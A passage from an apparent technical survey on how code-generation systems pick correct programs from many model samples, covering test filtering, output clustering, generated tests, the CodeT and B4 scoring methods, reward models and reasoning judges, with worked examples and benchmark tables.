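| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 86.3% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 79.6% | 51.2% |

Suppose that 1% of the samples for a task are correct and that 4% of the wrong ones pass the public tests. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 correct programs and 396 wrong ones pass, so about 80% of the programs that pass are wrong, even though the tests filtered out 96% of the wrong programs. If better tests cut the 4% to 1%, 99 wrong programs pass, and about half of the programs that pass are wrong. The rates are invented, but the results are close to those measured for the 3B model.

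Orlanski and colleagues also found that the choice of tests made little difference. The false discovery rate for a given problem typically varied by only three to five percentage points between random selections. They conclude that wrong programs tend to fail many tests, so any one test is about as good as another. That may be true of the many wrong programs that fail immediately, but more than half of the programs that passed ten tests were still wrong, and those fail only on particular inputs. Random CodeContests tests are also similar to each other, because about 193 of the roughly 204 tests per problem in the test set are mutated copies of existing inputs. The finding therefore gives little reason to think that a public example is as good as a test written to catch a specific mistake.

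Averages across tasks can exaggerate the apparent contradiction, because the wrong programs that pass are concentrated on a few tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks with 1,000 samples each. On six of them, nothing passes. On each of three others, five correct programs pass and no wrong ones do. On the last, no program is correct but 200 wrong ones pass. Only about 2% of all wrong programs pass, yet 200 of the 215 passing programs, or 93%, are wrong. A system that submits one passing program per task, where there is one, submits three correct programs and one wrong one. In the earlier two-group model, pooling the passing programs made selection look better than it was, but here it makes selection look much worse.

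AlphaCode's example tests rejected over 99% of wrong programs on average, but the model wrote so many wrong programs that, on about three problems in five, every program submitted after this filtering was wrong.

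## Choosing among the survivors by comparing their outputs

Programs that pass the same public tests can give different answers on other inputs. A system can use these differences to choose among the survivors without knowing the right answers. It generates new inputs, runs every survivor on them, and groups the programs whose outputs are identical. It then submits one program from each group, from largest to smallest, until it reaches the submission limit.

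Li and colleagues added this step, which they call clustering, to AlphaCode after the filtering stage. Two programs that behave the same way will usually pass or fail the hidden tests together, so submitting both wastes an attempt. Starting with the largest group also relies on the assumption that correct programs produce the same outputs while wrong programs fail in many different ways.

### Two cases with 100 survivors

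Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The public tests are [3, 1, 2], with the answer 2, and [5, 9, 4], with the answer 5. A hundred samples pass both. The system then runs those samples on two more inputs, [7, 7, 2] and [−5, −1, −3]. The correct answers are 2 and −3, but the system doesn't have them.

| Outputs | What the program does | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
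| 2 and −3 | Solves the task | 55 | 30 |
| 7 and −3 | Counts a repeated number twice | 25 | 55 |
| 2 and 0 | Starts its search at zero, so it fails on negative numbers | 15 | 10 |
| 7 and 0 | Makes both mistakes | 5 | 5 |

In case A, the largest group is correct, so one submission is enough. A random survivor would be correct 55% of the time. In case B, most of the programs ignore the word "distinct", so the system submits a wrong program. A random survivor would be correct 30% of the time. With two submissions, the system also solves case B, because the correct group is the second largest. Two random survivors would solve it 51% of the time.

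Drawing more samples doesn't help in case B. If a survivor is picked at random, the chance of solving a task levels off at the precision of the survivors. If the pick comes from the largest group, the chance approaches 100% when the correct behaviour is the most common one, and zero when a wrong behaviour is more common.

The choice of inputs matters too. If the system had tried only the list of negative numbers in case A, the correct programs and those that count repeats would have formed one group of 80, with only 69% of them correct. Correct programs can also end up in different groups when a problem accepts several answers.

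### AlphaCode's gain at different sample sizes

Li and colleagues measured the effect of clustering on their 117 validation problems, with ten submissions per problem. The table shows the share of problems solved by models with one billion (1B) and 41 billion (41B) parameters.

| Samples | 1B, filtering only | 1B, with clustering | 41B, filtering only | 41B, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
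| 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 18.0% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

For the 1B model, clustering made no difference at 1,000 samples but added 4.2 points at a million. At this model's average pass rate on the problems it solved, about 14 of 1,000 samples survive, and the system can submit most of them without clustering. With a million samples, about 14,000 survive.

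The 41B model gained 4.1 points at 1,000 samples, even though it had about as many survivors. But 4.1 points is only about five problems, and on a separate test set the gain was 0.8 points at 1,000 samples and 1.9 points at 100,000.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that had about 50,000 survivors per problem. AlphaCode 2 kept the ten largest groups and used a separate scoring model to pick one program from each. Programs in a group gave the same outputs on the generated inputs, so the scoring model could help only where those inputs had missed a difference, such as one program being too slow for the largest hidden test. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 Codeforces problems within ten attempts, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. But its generator was also much better, and Google DeepMind published no comparison with filtering alone.

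### Finding inputs that separate the programs

AlphaCode used a model trained to write test inputs from problem statements, and some of the inputs broke the problem's rules. Such an input is useless in an ordinary test because it has no correct output, but it can still help with grouping, which only compares how programs behave. If one program crashes on an illegal input while another prints an answer, they probably work differently.

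Invalid inputs can also do harm, because correct programs may handle them differently. In case A, suppose the system adds the input [6, 6], which has no second-largest distinct number. Of the 55 correct programs, 20 might return nothing, 20 might raise an error and 15 might return −1. The 25 programs that count repeats would all return 6, making them the largest group.

Later systems therefore checked their inputs. For the 2024 informatics olympiad, OpenAI's o1-ioi model wrote programs that generate random inputs and other programs, called validators, that check them. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. It collected 256 inputs for each subtask, which is a part of a problem with its own rules and points.

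GenCluster, which Samadi and colleagues built for the 2025 olympiad, used the same 75% rule to collect 100 inputs per subtask. It depends more on valid inputs than AlphaCode did, because it discards any group that produces an empty output on any input. A single illegal input that crashes the correct programs could eliminate all of them. Samadi and colleagues also found that adding inputs makes the groups purer but smaller and more numerous, so it is harder to reach the right one within 50 submissions.

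Random inputs often miss the unusual cases where programs' outputs differ. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases with coverage-guided fuzzing. This kind of fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs and keeps those that reach parts of the code no earlier input reached. The paper's system, DiffCodeGen, draws 18 samples, fuzzes one of them for a minute, and runs all 18 on the inputs the fuzzer kept.

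He, Wang and colleagues expect that it matters little which sample they fuzz, because all the samples come from the same task description. But a fuzzer can only look for branches in the program it is running. If that program has no special code for repeated numbers, a list with repeats may reach no new branches, and the fuzzer may not keep it.

### Choosing the program that agrees most with the others

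Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, introduced a selection rule called MBR-Exec, which compares programs in pairs. For a set of samples P and a set of test inputs T, it picks

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p \in P} \sum_{q \in P} \max_{t \in T} \mathbb{1}[p(t) \ne q(t)]$$

The indicator is 1 if programs p and q give different outputs on input t, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum over the inputs, two programs disagree if their outputs differ on even one input. The sum is therefore the number of samples that disagree with p, and the program with the lowest sum belongs to the largest group. A program that crashes counts as disagreeing with all the others, so crashing programs can't win by forming a large group. If several programs tie, the method picks the one the generator gave the highest probability.

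MBR-Exec raised Codex's accuracy on Spider, a benchmark of database queries, from 48.5% with a single sample to 63.6% with 25 samples. Shi and colleagues did not compare MBR-Exec with filtering on public tests.

*DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) drew 50 samples per problem from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct and compared choosing one with public tests, with MBR-Exec, and with both.

| Benchmark | Random sample | MBR-Exec only | Public tests only | Public tests, then MBR-Exec | Coverage |
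|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 30.2% | 49.5% | 59.7% | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| MBPP+ (cleaned subset) | 41.9% | 57.8% | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.3% | 23.7% | 29.6% | 38.7% | 44.1% |

Public tests alone did better than agreement alone on all three benchmarks, and combining them did best. MBR-Exec achieved 63% to 76% of the gain that was still possible after filtering. It also benefited more from extra samples after filtering. Without the filter, extra samples raised its score only moderately, probably because programs with common mistakes that the public tests would have caught could still get the most votes.

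These gains are probably higher than a user would get, because Li, Fernandes and colleagues compared the programs on the inputs of the hidden tests. They didn't use the expected outputs, but programs that agree on every hidden input must all pass or all fail, so no wrong program could be grouped with correct ones. A system that has to find its own inputs can easily group wrong programs with correct ones.

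Requiring identical outputs treats two programs that differ on one input in a hundred the same as two that differ on every input. DiffCodeGen instead measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which they differ. It repeatedly merges the closest groups until two remain, and picks the program in the larger group with the smallest total distance to the rest of that group.

With GPT-4.1 nano on LiveCodeBench, this raised the success rate from 47.4% to 54.4%. Picking the most central of all 18 programs without grouping reached 53.4%, so grouping added only about one point. He, Wang and colleagues designed the method for functions that have no tests yet and disabled public tests when they compared it with other methods, so its gain over filtering is unknown.

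### When the largest group is wrong

In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agreement between outputs is misleading. They ran programs from two small Qwen3 models on ten model-written inputs per LiveCodeBench problem, plus the problem statement's example inputs. They then counted how often each program's output matched the most common output.

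Programs that matched on every input were still wrong 44.2% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter model and 51.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. About 74% of all programs from each model were wrong, so full agreement multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 3.6 for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger one. These programs had not been filtered by public tests, so the rates for survivors may differ. The measurement also doesn't separate programs that shared a mistake with the majority from those that failed on a case the inputs missed.

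Programs that matched on half the inputs or fewer were wrong more than 91% of the time. When a wrong program is worse than no program, a system could return nothing if agreement is low.

Group size did not help with selection on olympiad problems. Samadi and colleagues drew 5,000 samples per subtask from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and compared several ways of choosing up to 50 submissions per problem.

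| Selection rule | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random samples | 300.1 |
| Samples with the longest reasoning | 277.4 |
| Largest groups first | 299.9 |
| Groups with the most common output on each input | 314.2 |
| Groups with the most wins in a tournament | 446.8 |

The tournament matches each group ten times against randomly chosen groups. In each match, the language model reads the program with the longest reasoning from each group and picks the better one. Choosing each group's program at random instead lowered the score to 406.5. The model's judgments therefore account for most of the gain, while grouping reduces the number of programs it has to compare. Even so, the tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing all the samples.

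Samadi and colleagues say that choosing by group size failed because the problems are so hard that the model rarely writes a correct program. Suppose only three of 100 programs are correct, and 96 of the wrong ones form twelve groups of eight. A system that submits from the ten largest groups never submits a correct program, while ten random picks include at least one 27% of the time. The lack of a public-test filter may have contributed too. GenCluster removes only samples that contain no code or don't compile before it forms groups, so programs that share a mistake the public tests would catch can still form large groups. The comparison also has no baseline that uses public tests alone.

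OpenAI's system for the 2024 olympiad ranked groups by score rather than size. It scored each program using a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public tests. A group's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each earlier submission from the group. OpenAI set the weights by simulating contests on problems from previous years. When the system had solved a subtask, it also used the accepted outputs to reject programs for harder subtasks that included the solved one.

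In simulated Codeforces contests, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection, 2092 with a public-test filter and 2214 with the full procedure. The filter added 285 points, and the rest of the procedure added 122. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* does not report how much of the 122 came from grouping and how much from the scoring function.

### What recent contest systems do

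OpenAI's next model, o3, did better on the 2024 olympiad problems without any grouping. From 1,024 samples per problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. A similar rule, choosing the longest reasoning, did worse than random selection with gpt-oss-120b, so this kind of rule is not reliable for every model. It may have worked for o3 because that model checked its own programs before answering. On problems where checking is hard, o3 often wrote a second solution that was simple but slow and compared its outputs with those of the fast one, which doesn't require known answers. Because the two programs use different methods, they are less likely to share a coding error, although both may be based on the same misreading of the problem.

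OpenAI reported that a later system scored 533.29 points at the 2025 olympiad, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level results at that year's world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). According to Samadi and colleagues, the companies disclosed few details of how these systems worked.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a method that relies more on the contest's verdicts. For the 2025 olympiad, the model generated 40 candidates per round for up to 50 rounds on each subtask. In each round, it was given its earlier submissions and the official verdicts on them. It scored 439.28 points with at most 2,000 samples and 507.66 with up to 5,000. GenCluster scored 446.75 with 5,000 samples per subtask, but the two systems used different generators, so we can't tell from these scores which way of choosing submissions is better.

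On the 2025 ICPC problems, the same model wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem and submitted those that passed an initial filter. It solved ten of the twelve problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) explains that under the contest rules, each wrong submission on a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's penalty time. A problem solved on the hundredth submission would add 33 hours of penalties in a five-hour contest. Because the model could submit so many programs, we can infer little from this result about how well it could choose a single one.

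Selection can still help when a single attempt is usually right. On one set of LiveCodeBench problems, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-5 nano's score from 88.5% to 91.2% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 64.6% to 73.2%. GPT-5 nano gained fewer points, but DiffCodeGen removed about a quarter of the failures for both models. On another set, it removed 26% of GPT-5 nano's failures and 14% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

How much a strong model can gain from comparing outputs depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. If it is right 90% of the time on every task, three independent samples include at least two correct ones 97.2% of the time, so a three-way vote removes most of the errors. A model that always solves nine tasks in ten and always makes the same mistake on the tenth also averages 90%, but comparing its outputs doesn't help. A team can distinguish these cases by drawing several samples on each task in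 a labelled set and counting how often the largest group of matching outputs is correct.

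## Choosing among the survivors with generated tests or a learned judge

When most survivors share a mistake, grouping them by their outputs selects a program with that mistake. Changing that choice requires evidence about the right answer. If no person can supply it, a language model can write more tests, or a model can read the programs and judge which is best.

A generated test needs to have the right expected output and make some wrong programs fail. In the earlier task of returning the second-largest distinct number in a list, a test with input [7, 7, 2] and expected output 2 does both, because it catches programs that count a repeated number twice. A test that expects 6 for [8, 6, 1] is also right, but it doesn't help choose among the survivors because they all pass it. A test that expects 4 for [4, 4, 1] is wrong, so it fails the correct programs and passes the ones that count repeats.

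A system can safely discard a program for failing a reliable public test, but not for failing a generated one. If each generated test is right 95% of the time, a set of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong test, and a single wrong test would eliminate every correct program. Most methods therefore use generated tests to rank programs rather than discard them. A wrong test that every program fails then does no harm, because it leaves the order unchanged.

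### Scoring programs and tests together

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ranks programs by how many tests they pass and how many other programs pass exactly the same tests. The model that writes the programs also writes the tests. Its prompt for the tests contains the task description with an empty function body, a comment asking it to check the function, and the start of an assertion, which it completes with an input and an expected output. CodeT samples 100 of these completions and keeps up to five assertions from each, for at most 500 tests per problem.

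CodeT next runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT submits any program from the top group, or one from each of the top groups if it may submit several.

The next table shows four programs that passed the public tests for the second-largest task and five more tests that the model wrote. The last two tests are wrong because the model did not account for the word "distinct".

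| Input | Expected output | Two correct programs | One that counts repeats | One that starts its search at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−5, −1, −3] | −3 | pass | pass | fail |
| [8, 6, 1] | 6 | pass | pass | pass |
| [7, 7, 2] | 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| [4, 4, 1] | 4 (wrong) | fail | pass | fail |
| [9, 9, 3] | 9 (wrong) | fail | pass | fail |
| Tests passed | | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| CodeT score | | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

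Choosing the program that passes the most tests would select the one that counts repeats. CodeT selects a correct program because two programs share the correct behaviour. But if a second sample also counted repeats, the group of programs that count repeats would score 2 × 4 = 8 and win. CodeT relies on wrong programs rarely behaving alike, so it can fail when the programs and the tests contain the same misreading of the problem.

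With an early Codex model on HumanEval, CodeT chose the correct group of programs on one task and a wrong group on another. The first task was to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. The correct group had 61 programs and passed 218 tests, while a group that handled the boundary wrongly had 30 programs and passed 226. The second task asked for a sort order that depends on the sum of a list's first and last values. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three correct ones passed 158. CodeT chose the wrong group because multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gave it 552, against 474 for the correct group.

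On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, the model wrote a correct program but CodeT did not rank it first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and untested edge cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task.

The results for a stronger Codex model, code-davinci-002, were:

| Benchmark | Samples | One random sample | CodeT | Coverage | Share of the possible gain |
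|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| MBPP | 100 | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 36% |
| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 23% |
| APPS, interview | 50 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 17% |
| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 4% |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 11% |

Grouping programs by their outputs on the same generated inputs, without using the expected outputs, scored 55.1% on HumanEval and 62.0% on MBPP. These scores were lower than those of selection that also used the expected outputs, so the expected outputs added useful information even though some were wrong. Selection with generated tests achieved the smallest share of the possible gain on the hardest problems, where the model is probably also worst at writing tests.

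These gains are over a sample picked at random. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the examples from the problem statements, so neither the generator nor the selection step had any public tests. The results apply to a user who has only a description, but they don't show what CodeT adds to a system that has already filtered on examples.

The quality of the tests matters more than the number. With ten tests per problem, CodeT scored 56.5% on HumanEval, achieving half the gain it made with up to 500. When CodeGen, a weaker model, used tests written by code-davinci-002 instead of its own, its HumanEval score rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Compute also limits the number of tests. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline with up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+ but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, because tests for the longer problems there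 take more compute to generate.

This agreement can also be used to choose tests. When there is no reference solution to check generated tests against, *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses an adaptation of CodeT's procedure to discard those that appear invalid.

### When CodeT's score works

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when each of these rules succeeds. Its model assumes that all correct programs pass the same tests, and that an incorrect program passes correct tests with one probability and incorrect tests with another.

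Counting passed tests becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows. But with a fixed set of tests, it becomes less reliable as the number of samples grows, because a larger batch is more likely to include a wrong program that passes more tests than the correct ones, and a single such program is enough to cause a wrong selection, as in the table above.

CodeT can improve with more samples. As the batch grows, each behaviour's share of the programs settles at a fixed value, and CodeT picks the behaviour with the highest product of that share and the number of tests passed. In the table, the correct programs pass three tests and the ones that count repeats pass four, so CodeT picks the correct behaviour only if its share is more than 4/3 of the other's. In case A of the previous section, 55% of the survivors were correct and 25% counted repeats, so CodeT would choose correctly. In case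 B the shares were 30% and 55%, so it would choose wrongly however many samples it drew.

CodeT can therefore fail on a hard task even if every test is correct. Suppose 1% of the programs are correct and pass all 100 tests, while 5% share a mistake and pass the same 60. CodeT scores the mistaken group 300 (5 × 60) and the correct group 100 (1 × 100), so it picks a mistaken program. Counting only the tests passed would pick a correct one.

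The B4 method tries to handle both situations. For each group, it supposes that only the group's programs and the tests they pass are correct, then calculates how probable the rest of the table would be. It assumes, based on measurements on HumanEval, that a wrong program seldom passes a wrong test, since both would have to make the same mistake. The score is a product of four Beta functions, which gives the method its name.

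If the program that counts repeats in the table were correct, the test expecting 2 for [7, 7, 2] would be wrong. Yet all three other programs pass that test, which the assumption makes very unlikely. With the settings from the paper's worked example, B4 scores the two correct programs about 145 times as high as the one that counts repeats. If a second program counted repeats, B4 would fail as well, scoring those two about four times as high as the correct ones. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. When a model misreads a problem, its wrong tests may match exactly what its wrong programs do.

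The comparison of the rules used problems with both correct and incorrect samples, with 100 programs and 100 tests for HumanEval and 50 of each for APPS.

| Benchmark and generator | Random | Most tests passed | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5% | 28.6% | 44.8% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2% | 57.8% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3% | 58.2% | 80.4% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
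| APPS introductory, Codex | 36.2% | 46.4% | 41.6% | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| APPS competition, Codex | 7.9% | 16.8% | 3.1% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

Counting passed tests did worse than picking at random for CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval. Choosing the largest group also did worse than random on the APPS competition problems, where correct programs are rare. B4's advantage over CodeT was largest on those problems. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers examined different settings on the same benchmarks without a separate validation set.

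A more exact calculation is unlikely to improve B4. B4 simplifies by treating all the programs in a group as correct together or wrong together. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, calculated each program's exact probability of being correct under the same model and compared the resulting choices. At B4's default settings, the choice did not change in any of 2,421 comparisons on one collection of results or 4,035 on another. With 80 other settings on the second collection, the choice changed in 85 of 107,600 comparisons. Nine of those changes affected the expected success rate, raising it in four cases and lowering it in five. Any real improvement would have to come from better prior assumptions or better tests.

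Another possible improvement is to give credit for partial agreement, as DiffCodeGen does when it compares outputs. If two programs agree on 90% of possible tests, they have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all of 20 random ones, so CodeT will usually put them in different groups. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each program by its average agreement with all the samples. The paper proves that this measure is less noisy than exact matching, and reports that such graded scores consistently beat exact ones with seven open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. Partial agreement doesn't correct a shared misreading, however, because programs that make the same mistake still raise each other's scores.

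### Writing an input to separate two programs

Generated tests are often wrong because the model has to predict the expected output. S\*, which Dacheng Li and colleagues published in 2025, asks the model only for an input. The model sees two candidate programs and writes an input on which they should behave differently. The system runs both programs on that input, and the model chooses between them after seeing the outputs.

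Given [7, 7, 2], a correct program returns 2 and one that counts repeats returns 7. The model only has to decide which of those is the second-largest distinct number, which is easier than spotting the difference in the code. It also doesn't have to consider inputs for which all the survivors give the same output. But the method still relies on the model's interpretation of the task. A model that overlooks the word "distinct" will choose 7, even when it is shown both outputs.

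Such a method can improve on public tests alone only for tasks where the survivors include both correct and wrong programs and the model finds an input on which their outputs differ.

### How many unreliable tests are enough

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* gives a guarantee for choosing the program that passes the most generated tests. Let N be the number of programs and K the number of tests. Let a be the chance that a test has a wrong expected output, and d the counterexample rate described earlier: the chance that a test is right and exposes the wrong program that is hardest to expose. If at least one program is correct, the tests are independent and d is greater than a, then

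$$\Pr[\text{wrong choice}] \le (N-1)\,e^{-K(d-a)^2/2}$$

The bound comes from comparing one correct program with one wrong program. A test increases the correct program's lead by one if only the correct program passes, which happens with probability at least d. It can reduce the lead by one only if its expected output is wrong, which happens with probability a. The lead therefore grows by at least d − a per test on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded terms falls far from its mean, gives the exponential term for the chance that the lead is zero or less after K tests. Summing over at most N − 1 wrong programs gives the full bound.

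With 32 programs and d − a = 0.2, the bound for 32 tests is 31 × e^(−0.64), or about 16, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 at 172 tests and reaches about 1% at 400. Halving the margin to 0.1 would quadruple the number of tests required.

Much of this comes from allowing for wrong tests. If every test were right and each wrong program had a one-in-five chance of failing each test, the chance that any of 31 wrong programs passed all 32 tests would be at most 31 × 0.8³², or about 2.5%, by the earlier union bound.

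Filtering makes the condition harder to meet because the wrong programs that remain fail only on unusual inputs, so d is small for them. If tests expose one such program 3% of the time but have wrong expected outputs 5% of the time, the bound doesn't apply, no matter how many tests the model writes.

The paper's method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), trains one model to write both programs and tests. In the first stage of training, a test earns a reward if a known correct solution passes it and it doesn't copy an example from the problem statement. This lowers a. In the second stage, the test must also make a particular wrong program fail, which raises d. That program comes from the model's own recent attempts and is included in its prompt. Training for the second goal from the start worked poorly because the model almost never earned a reward.

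To select a program, the model writes one test for each of its samples, and the system runs every program on every test. The next table shows success rates on LiveCodeBench for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 32 samples per problem. The reward model, InternLM2-7B-reward, scores each program without running it.

| Selection method | Untrained model | After TCS training |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 28.56% | 37.03% |
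| Reward model | 42.65% | 43.01% |
| Model's own tests | 43.01% | 48.79% |
| Public tests only | 45.99% | not reported |
| Public tests, then reward model | 46.24% | 53.40% |
| Public tests, then model's own tests | 46.15% | 54.75% |

The untrained model's own tests add more than 14 points when no other selection method is used. After filtering on the public tests, they add only 0.16 points, and the reward model adds 0.25.

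Training made a difference. On TACO, the trained model scored 36.26% with 16 samples and one public test. Ranking the survivors by the model's own tests raised the score to 39.40%, and ranking them with the reward model instead gave 37.67%. Using tests from CodeRM-8B, a separate model trained to write unit tests, gave 35.90%, slightly below filtering alone. A version of the TCS model trained only to write correct tests gained less than one point from them after filtering, so the larger gain depended on the second stage of training. TACO has no public tests, so the evaluation used each problem's first hidden test, which makes the filter look slightly better than it would with a separate example.

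In an AtCoder example from the TCS paper, three of 32 samples passed every public test, and one generated test eliminated the two wrong ones. A test like that is more useful than many tests that repeat the public examples with different numbers.

Without public tests, going from one generated test per program to four also raised the trained model's LiveCodeBench score, from 48.79% to 50.53%. Each test used about a third as many tokens as a program, so four tests used more tokens than the program itself. TCS also requires known correct solutions for training, though not for selection.

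### Reward models before and after filtering

A judge that doesn't run the code avoids the problem of wrong expected outputs, but it has to predict what each program will do. Orlanski and colleagues trained reward models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to judge programs this way. Each training example paired a correct program with a wrong one for the same problem, and training widened the gap between their scores. The problems came from CodeContests and a set of school mathematics questions answered with code.

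The next table adds the larger reward model to the earlier comparison, which used a vote for the most common program text. The generator and the number of samples are unchanged.

| Benchmark | No filter: text vote | No filter: reward model | One test: text vote | One test: reward model | Ten tests: text vote | Ten tests: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 2.55% | 6.34% | 15.72% | 16.86% | 17.12% | 18.06% |
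| HumanEval | 84.21% | 81.37% | 87.62% | 85.98% | 92.46% | 90.05% |
| MBPP | 66.36% | 69.70% | 76.07% | 77.04% | 86.06% | 86.57% |

On CodeContests, running a single test improves selection far more than the reward model does. After that test, the reward model adds 1.1 points, or 23% of the gain still possible. It adds more when the generator is stronger. With the 14-billion-parameter generator and one test, it raised the score from 22.76% to 25.52%, or 30% of the gain still possible.

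On HumanEval, the reward model did worse than the text vote at every stage. The vote is strong on these short functions, and the reward model had not been trained on such problems. This result is a reason to compare a reward model with a free rule like the vote before paying to run it.

Orlanski and colleagues looked for faults in CodeContests programs that failed the first test even though the reward model ranked them in its top 16. Some patterns were 20 to 46 times as common in these programs as in correct ones, including loops that run while a list still has items, arithmetic on very large integers, and code that removes items from a list while looping over it. The model also often failed to catch programs that used `/` for division where they needed `//`. In Python, `7 / 2` gives 3.5 and `7 // 2` gives 3. The faulty and correct versions look almost the same to a model that reads text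 because they differ by one character, but running them reveals the difference. This fault appeared in 2.9% of all the programs and 3.4% of those that the reward model ranked in its top 16.

They also report that programs removed by the test filter had an average rank of 65 out of 128, and conclude that the reward model ranked them too highly. This average is weaker evidence than the list of specific faults. On CodeContests, ten tests remove at least 90% of the programs, and if 90% are wrong, even a perfect ranking gives the wrong ones an average rank of only about 71.

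These results support running the public tests first. The tests remove many of the programs that would mislead the reward model and leave it fewer to score. When ten tests were run first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model processed 66 programs a second instead of 23. One ordinary test can also catch many of the faults the model misses. But to reject wrong programs that pass the public tests, the model has to judge how they handle unusual inputs, and the gains there are small.

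### Judges that reason about the code

A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before it chooses. *JURIST* describes a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that takes a problem and two programs, analyzes edge cases, running time and the like, and picks the better program. When there are more than two candidates, it compares up to eight random pairs and selects the program that wins most often.

JURIST was trained on whether the program it chose passed the unit tests, so nobody had to label the data. Most of the available training problems were older and easier than the test problems, and their programs came from weaker models. The researchers therefore used a small set of newer problems, with programs from stronger models, to learn how heavily to weight the older data. This reached 84.7% on the test problems, compared with 82.8% when they combined the two sets without learned weights.

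The test set has 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025, with four programs for each from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale.

| Judge | All problems | Hard problems | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.0% | 54.9% | none |
| DeepSeek GRM, 16B | 83.2% | 67.2% | not reported |
| JURIST, 1.7B | 84.7% | 73.8% | $0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 72.1% | $62.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 73.8% | $106.48 |
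| Perfect choice | 87.0% | 75.4% | |

JURIST achieved 79% of the possible gain, and its judging cost less than 0.5% as much as either Claude model's. The comparison depends on only 31 problems, because all four programs were correct on 83 others and all four were wrong on 17. By my count from the published percentages, JURIST chose correctly on 28 of the 31, DeepSeek GRM on 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30.

 

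The judge helped less with weaker generators. With eight programs per problem, it raised the success rate from 23.3% to 26.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 36.9% to 38.9% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. These models may have written few correct programs for the judge to choose, but the paper doesn't report the success rate that perfect selection would have achieved for them, so we can't confirm this.

*JURIST* reports no results on programs already filtered by the public tests. Its judge sees only the problem and the code, so the examples in the problem statement might have caught some of the wrong programs it rejected, with little compute. To measure what a reasoning judge adds to public tests, an evaluator would have to run it only on the survivors and compare its choice with a random survivor, using problems where some survivors are correct and others are wrong.

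## Writing and repairing code with the tests in view

Systems can use a judge or generated tests to choose among finished programs. Many also let the generator read the tests, or tell it which ones failed, so it can revise its code. This often produces more correct programs, but passing those tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct, because the generator could have fitted its code to them.

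Suppose a generator writes one program for each of 100 tasks without seeing the public tests. Forty programs are correct and pass, ten are wrong but pass, and fifty are wrong and fail, so precision is 80% (40 out of 50). The system then shows the generator the failed tests and asks it to revise the fifty failures. Ten of the revised programs are correct, and twenty are wrong but pass. The system now solves 50 tasks instead of 40, but precision has fallen to 62.5% (50 out of 80). If the system submits only passing programs, gaining one point for each correct one and losing one for each wrong one, its score drops from 30 to 20.

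In this example, the false positive rate rises from 17% (10 of 60 wrong programs) to 60% (30 of 50). A rate measured on code written without the tests therefore can't be used for code revised against them.

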